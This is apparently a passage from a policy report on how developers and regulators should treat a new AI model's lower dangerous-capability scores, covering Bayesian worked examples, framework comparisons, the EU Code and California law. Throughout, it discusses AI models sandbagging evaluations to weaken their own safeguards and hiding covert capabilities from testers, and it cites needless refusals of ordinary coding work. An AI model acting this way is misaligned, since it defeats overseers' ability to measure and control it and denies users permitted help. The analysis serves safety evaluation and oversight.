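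In an invented example, a model's score has fallen and the evaluator has already ruled out chance and an unequal comparison. (GPT-6.2 Astra has not reached this stage.) The evaluator initially assigns a 45% probability to under-elicitation, 5% to sandbagging and 50% to a real loss of capability. A skilled team then works on the model with better tools, larger budgets and some extra training, but fails to restore the score.

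Such a team would fail perhaps 20% of the time if the model has the ability and the first test merely failed to draw it out, 30% of the time if the model is sandbagging, and 80% of the time if the loss is real. The last figure is below 100% because good tools can sometimes make up for a real loss.

| Explanation | Starting estimate | Chance that strong elicitation fails | Starting estimate × chance | New estimate |
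|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under-elicitation | 45% | 0.2 | 0.090 | 18% |
| Sandbagging | 5% | 0.3 | 0.015 | 3% |
| Real loss | 50% | 0.8 | 0.400 | 79% |

The products add up to 0.505, and 0.400 divided by 0.505 is about 79%. The failed attempt is good evidence of a real loss because it would have been unlikely under the other two explanations.

Now suppose the team only rewrote the prompt and ran the test again. That would often fail whatever the cause, say 70% of the time for under-elicitation, 80% for sandbagging and 90% for a real loss. A failure would therefore raise the estimated probability of a real loss only from 50% to about 56%. Three failures would raise it only to 67% if the attempts were independent, and they probably wouldn't be, since the same team would tend to miss the same things each time.

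A successful attempt to restore the score is informative even if it took little effort. The estimated probability of a real loss drops to 20% if the strong attempt succeeds and to 26% if the weak one does. An evaluator can therefore start with the weak attempt and stop if it works, but shouldn't conclude much if it fails.

These figures depend on the starting estimates. If sandbagging started at 20% and the other two explanations were reduced in proportion, the probabilities after the strong attempt failed would be 71% for a real loss and 13% for sandbagging. Reviewers who disagree about sandbagging can each enter their own estimate and see whether the difference changes the decision. The calculation also assumes that only one explanation is true, but a model may have lost some ability and also be under-elicited.

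The weakest part is usually the estimate of how often elicitation fails. Evaluators can measure this rate on models with a known hidden ability, and shouldn't guess it after seeing the result. If the team misses the ability in four cases out of ten, the 0.2 in the table should be 0.4, and the estimated probability of a real loss falls from 79% to about 67%.

Even 79% may be too low for some decisions, because it leaves about a one in five chance that the new model still has the ability. That is probably acceptable for deciding what to investigate next, but it is a poor basis for removing safeguards against a biological attack, since removing them by mistake could do far more harm than keeping them unnecessarily.

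### When the case for safety rests on limited capability

How much an error in a score matters depends on what else protects people. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against human intentions. They agreed that the risk was low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on the safeguards and alignment training, and found Anthropic's report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment.

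The review was fairly light. It relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it, though it made no redactions. The reviewers were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk, which is a serious concern because the argument has to be repeated with each new model.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight claims about misalignment, the first of which is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harmful things without getting caught. Anthropic also lists limitations, including that these capabilities may be stronger and evaluation awareness more common than it believes, and that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

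Covert capabilities are especially hard to measure because the skill being tested is the same skill that would let a model fake a low score. A low score on a biology test could also be wrong because the model hid its knowledge, but knowing biology doesn't make a model good at hiding. In tests of covert ability, the models most able to produce a false low score are also the ones for which it would be most dangerous.

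A rough calculation shows why a misleadingly low capability score matters more when other safeguards are weak. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has harmful aims, a 5% chance that it is capable enough to act on them unnoticed, and a 50% chance that the remaining safeguards would then fail. The risk is the product of these, 0.25%. If weak elicitation hid the model's capability and the 5% should have been 40%, the risk would be 2%. With strong safeguards that fail only 2% of the time, the same mistake would raise the risk from 0.01% to 0.08%. The risk is eight times higher in both cases, but the increase is 25 times larger with the weak safeguards.

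Limited capability is still a legitimate reason to think a model is safe. A model that can't carry out an attack doesn't need perfect safeguards, and ability is often easier to test than intentions. But this reason tends to stop applying as models improve. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the risk that AI might greatly speed up AI research. METR had much more access this time, including a private version of the report and extensive other unpublished data. It again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The blog post on the report adds that Anthropic's best task-based tests for this risk had become saturated.

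The slight fall in GPT-6.2 Astra's High biology scores has little practical effect, since OpenAI applies its High safeguards anyway. The Critical tests matter more, because the case for not adding stronger biological safeguards rests partly on the model scoring below their thresholds. GPT-6 Astra had scored 0.528 on the virus-shell test, against a provisional threshold of 0.600, so a modest elicitation gap could have hidden an ability to reach the threshold. Mowshowitz doubted that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached Critical for biology, but wasn't confident that it hadn't. OpenAI's elicitation effort would therefore be more useful on the Critical tests than on finding out why the model knows slightly less molecular biology.

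## What safety frameworks and laws do with a lower score, and what they should do

A developer may have to choose safeguards for a new model before anyone knows why its score fell. Safety frameworks deal mostly with models that become more capable. They set out when a rise in ability calls for more testing, but leave developers to decide much of what to do after a fall.

### What the three frameworks require

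Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all the models it has publicly deployed by a chosen date. Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis if it releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. A model that scores no higher than an assessed one doesn't trigger this requirement. Anthropic covers that model in the next regular report, and can analyse it together with similar models if the company justifies the grouping.

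Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no explicit rule for lowering a model's classification. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its "ASL-3" protections, which include classifiers, access controls and security measures, against known chemical and biological weapons. The promise is tied to a capability threshold, so it could presumably exclude a weaker model that Anthropic concluded was below the threshold. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, would make that decision. They need approval from the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust only when the argument relies heavily on other companies' models posing similar risks.

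Anthropic no longer has a fixed response for when it can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold. It recommends that developers make a strong argument that the risk is contained, and it expects to meet that standard itself but doesn't guarantee it. In May 2025, under an earlier version of its policy, it switched on the ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

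OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies to every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, and to smaller updates whose abilities rise unexpectedly. A new flagship therefore gets a full assessment whatever its scores, but a minor update that scores no higher may not. OpenAI rates models individually, so a successor can get a lower rating than its predecessor. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and advises the company's leaders, who decide. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a model rated High needs safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development.

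On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical hacking ability in its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI ran more tests, and on September 1 its *Path to Astra* gave the model a Critical rating, the first for any OpenAI model. The framework behind these ratings may soon change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting it in August because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds.

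Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, distinguishes new models from new versions of existing ones. Two versions count as the same model if their abilities come mainly from the same foundational training run. A new frontier model gets a full assessment before its first external release, except for low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers. A later version gets a full assessment only if it has become materially more capable and the increase could undermine the earlier case for its safety. A version that scores no higher would normally get only a lighter check of factors such as its size and general benchmark results.

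| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a full assessment | A regular report every 3–6 months, or a public model significantly more capable than those already analysed | Any frontier model planned for release, or an update with an unexpected jump in ability | A new frontier model, or a version with a material rise in ability |
| Can a classification go down? | No explicit rule | Yes in effect, since each model gets its own rating | No explicit rule, but a model below every threshold counts as acceptable |
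| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" |
| If a threshold can't be ruled out | A strong argument for safety, with past cases of precautionary safeguards | More tests, with past cases of precautionary ratings | An alert threshold below the real one, then a closer assessment and a response plan |

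Google DeepMind compares each new version with the last one that had a full assessment, which helps catch small increases that add up. Suppose five versions in a row each gain two points, and a two-point gain never counts as material. A developer that compared each version only with the one before would never reassess the model, even though its score had risen by ten points. Comparing it with the last assessed version would show the full ten-point increase.

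### Reasoning from a stronger model

Anthropic tried to hold down Claude Opus 4.7's hacking scores during training, and when it released the model in April 2026, the scores were nearly the same as those of Opus 4.6. Anthropic didn't need to know whether the attempt had worked, because it based its risk decision on a comparison with Claude Mythos Preview, which scored higher on every relevant evaluation.

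This argument holds only if the risks from Mythos Preview are acceptable, Opus 4.7 is no more capable in any dangerous respect, and nothing else about Opus 4.7 makes it more dangerous.

The comparison of ability is convincing for hacking. Mythos Preview's lead on CyberGym was well above the margin of error, and its lead on the Firefox test was so large that the lower-scoring model could be more capable only if weak elicitation had hidden an enormous amount of its ability. A gap that large makes it much less important to find out why a model scored lower than some other predecessor.

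It is harder to show that nothing else made Opus 4.7 more dangerous, because Anthropic released it to the public but gave Mythos Preview only to a small group of partners. So comparing the two models could not determine the risk of misuse without separate evidence about safeguards. Anthropic had some of that evidence from its tests with the classifiers switched on.

The comparison works better for the risk that a model acts against human intentions, because that risk depends less on how many outsiders can use the model. But Opus 4.7 could have been less capable than Mythos Preview and still more inclined to misbehave, so it needed its own tests of behaviour.

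A developer who reasons this way also carries over any mistake in the stronger model's assessment. If the same faulty harness lowered both models' scores, Mythos Preview might still be the more capable model, but the developer couldn't conclude from either score that the model was below a threshold.

### The EU's "similarly safe" provision

The EU has written this kind of reasoning into its rules. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission, the chapter is relevant only to the small number of companies with models advanced enough to pose "systemic risk". For each of these risks, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, a developer may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference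 model.

The reference model must have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025, or have gone through the Code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result. In the second case, the EU's AI Office must also have received a report on the model. The developer must know the reference model well, which is assumed if the developer built it, and must have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

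The new model then has to meet three conditions:

1. The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. On relevant, state-of-the-art, "light-weight" benchmarks, all its scores are lower than or equal to the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
3. The developer knows of no difference in architecture, capabilities, tendencies, access to tools or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to think it has risen.

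The developer must also leave a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement errors and missing information. If the reference model later stops qualifying as one, the developer has six months to find another or to complete everything it had skipped.

Similarly safe status removes much of the outside scrutiny, but the developer must still do its own risk assessment and report to the AI Office. For a risk the status covers, the developer doesn't have to bring in independent evaluators before release or give outside researchers free access afterwards. If the status covers every identified risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly updates to its report and doesn't have to publish a summary of it.

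Opus 4.7 would probably meet the condition on scores if Mythos Preview were the reference model. The condition on differences would be harder to meet, because the Code lists a model's release strategy and its number of users among the sources of risk. GPT-6.2 Astra would have difficulty meeting either condition with GPT-6 Astra as its reference, since some of its virology scores were slightly higher and its early refusals were much weaker.

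### Whether the provision rewards weak elicitation

On paper, the benchmarks must follow the Code's general rules for evaluations, which require developers to use state-of-the-art methods to minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model, such as sandbagging. Developers must at least match the elicitation that realistic attackers could manage, and give their testers enough engineering support to fix software bugs and refusals that artificially lower scores. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers against this standard.

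The condition on scores gives developers an incentive to stop tuning early. Suppose a reference model scored 60% after weeks of tuning. The new model scores 57% in the same harness and would score 66% with equal tuning. If the developer stops at 57%, the model meets the condition. If the developer does the extra tuning, the model fails and outside evaluators have to come in. Stopping early would probably break the elicitation rule, but the developer would no longer have to invite the independent evaluators most likely to notice.

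That leaves the AI Office, to which the developer must send a justification, a description of the elicitation, and at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation. If a tool-format fault spoiled 9% of runs, as in the invented case in the section on elicitation, five random samples would include no spoiled run about 62% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more samples, but it needs a reason to suspect a problem.

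Requiring that *all* scores be no higher also gives a developer a reason to call fewer benchmarks relevant. If the two models are really equal and chance decides each independent benchmark, the new model will score no higher on all of them a quarter of the time with two benchmarks, but only about once in a thousand tries with ten.

The "negligible margin of error" is meant to help with this, but the Code gives no number. A developer could mistakenly read it as the benchmark's own 95% margin. On a test of 50 questions with scores near 50%, that margin is about 20 points, and a model that was really ten points better would pass about 83% of the time. "Negligible" suggests a much stricter standard, such as the non-inferiority test described earlier with a margin of one or two points.

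The Code also doesn't clearly prevent drift. A similarly safe model that completes its own risk assessment can apparently serve as the reference for the next one, and the Code permits a minor increase each time. The requirement to have no other grounds for concern should eventually stop a long chain of such increases. Google DeepMind's rule of comparing each model with the last fully assessed version would be clearer.

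The provision forbids weak elicitation but rewards it and makes it hard to detect. Developers could keep the exemption from a full outside evaluation, but an independent tester would first check that both models had received the same elicitation effort. This modest change would fix most of the problem. METR's (2025) sample framework, which any developer can adapt, has a section on similarly safe models, and developers could add the check there without waiting for the EU to amend the Code.

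### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. As enacted, it covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, so a low score doesn't exempt a model. A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, including the results and the role of outside evaluators.

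The Act sets no capability thresholds, elicitation standards, or rules for what to do when scores fall. Each large developer chooses its own thresholds and decides when a modified version needs new disclosures, so the law mostly holds companies to their own frameworks. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit the Californian law and the EU Code. Anthropic also addresses the law's specific requirements in separate documents.

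The Act's most relevant provision for a lower score is its ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer could violate it by announcing a fall in risk while knowing that its evaluation harness had broken. A developer that had never checked the harness might not be liable, because the ban excludes reasonable statements made in good faith. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small for a company of this size.

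### Three possible policies

None of these rules specifies how far a developer should relax its safeguards after a lower score. Developers have broadly three policies to choose from.

Safety frameworks and laws should keep the predecessor's safeguards in place until someone shows that the new model has really lost dangerous capabilities, because most possible causes of a lower score leave the danger unchanged. This also removes the incentive for weak testing, since a low score alone wouldn't justify relaxing the safeguards.

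If a model really has lost a dangerous ability, keeping strict safeguards on it means vaccine researchers and network defenders still face refusals that protect nobody. Safeguards also affect people doing unrelated work, as Claude Fable 5's refusals on an ordinary coding test showed. And if strict safeguards stay on regardless of what a model can do, its developer has less reason to spend money on filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data.

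Whether to keep safeguards that may be needless depends on the size of the possible harm. In the previous section's worked example, a strong team failed to restore a model's score, and the chance that the ability was still there fell to 21%. If needless blocking does 1 unit of harm, keeping the safeguards does an expected 0.79 units, because there is a 79% chance they are needless. Removing them does an expected 21% of the harm that would follow from a mistake, so keeping them is better if that harm is more than about 3.8 times the harm from needless blocking. The harm is surely that large for biological weapons that could kill many people, but it may not be for minor hacking tools that are already easy to get.

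**Safety frameworks and laws should require each model to be reassessed from scratch.** The old tests may not cover what is new about a model. It can score lower than its predecessor on every biology quiz yet be better at running laboratory software. A fresh assessment also doesn't repeat earlier mistakes, such as the long-unnoticed gap in Anthropic's classifiers.

Full assessments take a lot of time, though. The EU Code gives 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most evaluations. SecureBio had 15 for GPT-6.2 Astra, which was OpenAI's third major release in about five months. Frequent testing can also make each round worse. In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval between its comprehensive assessments from three months to six, after finding that the three-month schedule forced its teams to favour frequent evaluations over thorough ones and better methods.

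Starting from scratch can also discard useful evidence. A score of 48% may look unremarkable until someone notices that the previous model got 60%.

**Scaling safeguards to the measured score** is the most attractive policy for users, who would face only the restrictions that each model seems to need. It follows the principle of proportionality, which is basic to both the EU Code and Google DeepMind's framework. It also rewards developers for making their models less dangerous, and they could apply it quickly to a large family of models.

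A rule that removes safeguards when a model scores below a threshold rewards a low score whatever the cause. A developer could avoid safeguards by testing lazily, and a model could reduce its own restrictions by sandbagging. A model could also score below the threshold by chance. Suppose the threshold is 50%, each model's true score is 52%, and the standard error is 3.5 points. A single test would put a model below the threshold 28% of the time. Over four such releases, there is about a 74% chance that at least one model would wrongly lose its safeguards.

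The policy becomes much safer if the developer uses the upper end of the score's uncertainty range instead of the score itself, and adds a margin for elicitation methods that outsiders may find later. A small test then leads to stricter safeguards because its result is less certain.

Frameworks and laws should probably keep the predecessor's level of protection by default, and require a full reassessment only when the developer wants to relax it. A reassessment is worth doing when its burden is smaller than that of the needless blocking it might end. In the example above, even a perfect reassessment would be worth at most 0.79 units. A developer that is content to keep its safeguards can do a lighter check and save its experts' time for models that might cross a new threshold.

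A developer that keeps the same level of protection still has to retest its safeguards, because a classifier that worked on the predecessor may miss the new model's style of answer, and the new model may be easier to jailbreak. The developer can also relax different safeguards at different times. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes several layers, including sandboxes during research, monitoring of internal use, and safeguards that block requests after release. If the evidence supports a change, it makes sense to relax some of the blocking first, since that is usually what bothers legitimate users, and to keep the monitoring, which would help show whether the decision was a mistake.

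### A decision table

The table shows how this approach applies to four findings when the predecessor was at or above a capability threshold. If the predecessor was below the threshold, there may be no extra safeguards to relax.

| Finding | Safeguards | Further tests | Disclosure | Retest when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unexplained fall | Keep the predecessor's level and confirm that it works on the new model | Matched settings, a paired comparison, effort curves, a sample of transcripts | Both scores, the word "unexplained", and the checks not yet done | The developer wants to relax safeguards, a new checkpoint appears, or six months pass |
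| Under-elicitation | Set them by the higher score plus a margin | Continue until the effort curve flattens, then apply the same fix to the predecessor and to related tests | The scores before and after, and what made the difference | Better tools, larger budgets, or an outside result above the margin |
| Recoverable loss | Private weights: keep them, and count the suppression as an extra layer. Public weights: assume the ability is present | A relearning test, a check for sandbagging, attempts through any fine-tuning service | How much training restored the ability, with the recipe only for trusted reviewers | Before offering fine-tuning or releasing weights, or after a theft or a new recovery method |
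| Loss that survives strong elicitation | Relax in stages, for that threshold only, and keep monitoring | Outside replication, and tests with documents, web search and specialist software | The case for relaxing, the upper end of the estimate, and what would reverse the decision | A new version, new tools, a large price cut, or an outside result above the estimate |

In a hypothetical example, a biology test has a threshold of 55%. The predecessor scored 60% and the new model scores 50%. The developer cannot yet explain the drop, so it keeps the old safeguards even though the new score is below the threshold.

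If a better harness raises the new model's score to 58%, the lower score was due to under-elicitation and the model is above the threshold. If the harness makes no difference but training on 200 related questions raises the score to 57%, the lost capability is recoverable, and the right safeguards depend on whether the weights are private or public.

Now suppose that neither method helps much and the final score is 51%, with an upper end of 54%. Outsiders have typically added 3 points to this developer's results, which would bring the upper end to 57%. That is still above the threshold, so the safeguards should stay. If the final score were 40%, with an upper end of 46%, adding 3 points would give 49%, and the developer would have a reasonable case for relaxing the safeguards.

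The case for relaxing safeguards would still cover only one threshold. A model that has lost its virology knowledge, for example, may need the same safeguards against misuse for hacking as before. If the predecessor remains available with weaker restrictions, relaxing the new model's safeguards may add little risk, but a review of the predecessor's safeguards should come first.

If there is evidence of sandbagging, the developer can treat the recovered score as it would after under-elicitation. But it also has to re-examine the model's other results, a step the table doesn't suggest.

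A small developer that can't afford the expensive tests can keep its safeguards, since the tests are needed only to justify relaxing them. It can put off testing until relaxing the safeguards would benefit users enough to justify the expense. The burden is heavier for a developer that wants to release weights, because it can't tighten the safeguards afterwards.

### When the evidence is weaker than the verdict

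Critics often say that developers draw firmer conclusions than their published evidence supports. METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report, for example, accepted the verdict but criticised the evidence for it. The problem is worse for a lower score, because a reader may see a verdict that the risk has not increased and a single number, without the harness, the budget or the number of attempts.

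The frameworks don't require much certainty. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, says the framework's sections on safeguards generally don't state how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of that framework, welcomes several of the 2026 changes but finds the new governance section thin and the framework still dependent on internal judgement. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes flexibility as the policy's basic design principle. He reviewed version 3.0, but later versions have kept the same basic structure.

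Developers can reply that publishing some evidence would help attackers or competitors. Anthropic cites public safety and trade secrets as reasons for redacting its Risk Reports. It shares the full reports with at least 200 employees, and it must get an outside review if a heavily redacted report covers a model that crosses its threshold for automated AI research. So the public evidence may be weaker than the evidence the company relied on.

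Private evidence doesn't always strengthen a verdict. METR's November review drew on much more of it and still left open whether Anthropic's models had crossed an early warning threshold. The requirement for outside review also depends on high capability, so it doesn't help when a model's low score is in doubt.

Developers also reply that nobody yet knows how to provide the certainty critics want. Anthropic used to require a sixfold buffer, measured in computing power, between a model's tested ability and a threshold. It dropped the figure in 2024 because the science wasn't mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments often involve some subjective analysis. Both are probably right about the science, but that uncertainty is a reason for a wider margin and a more modest conclusion. With the tests they already run, far more developers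 could support the statement "We could not rule out a gain of four points, so we kept the safeguards" than the statement "the model is less capable".

Anthropic also argues that if careful companies stop to gather better evidence while others continue, the least careful will set the pace of development. This may justify releasing a model before every question about it is answered. It is a poor reason to relax the safeguards on a model whose lower score nobody has explained, because the company can release that model with the old safeguards in place.
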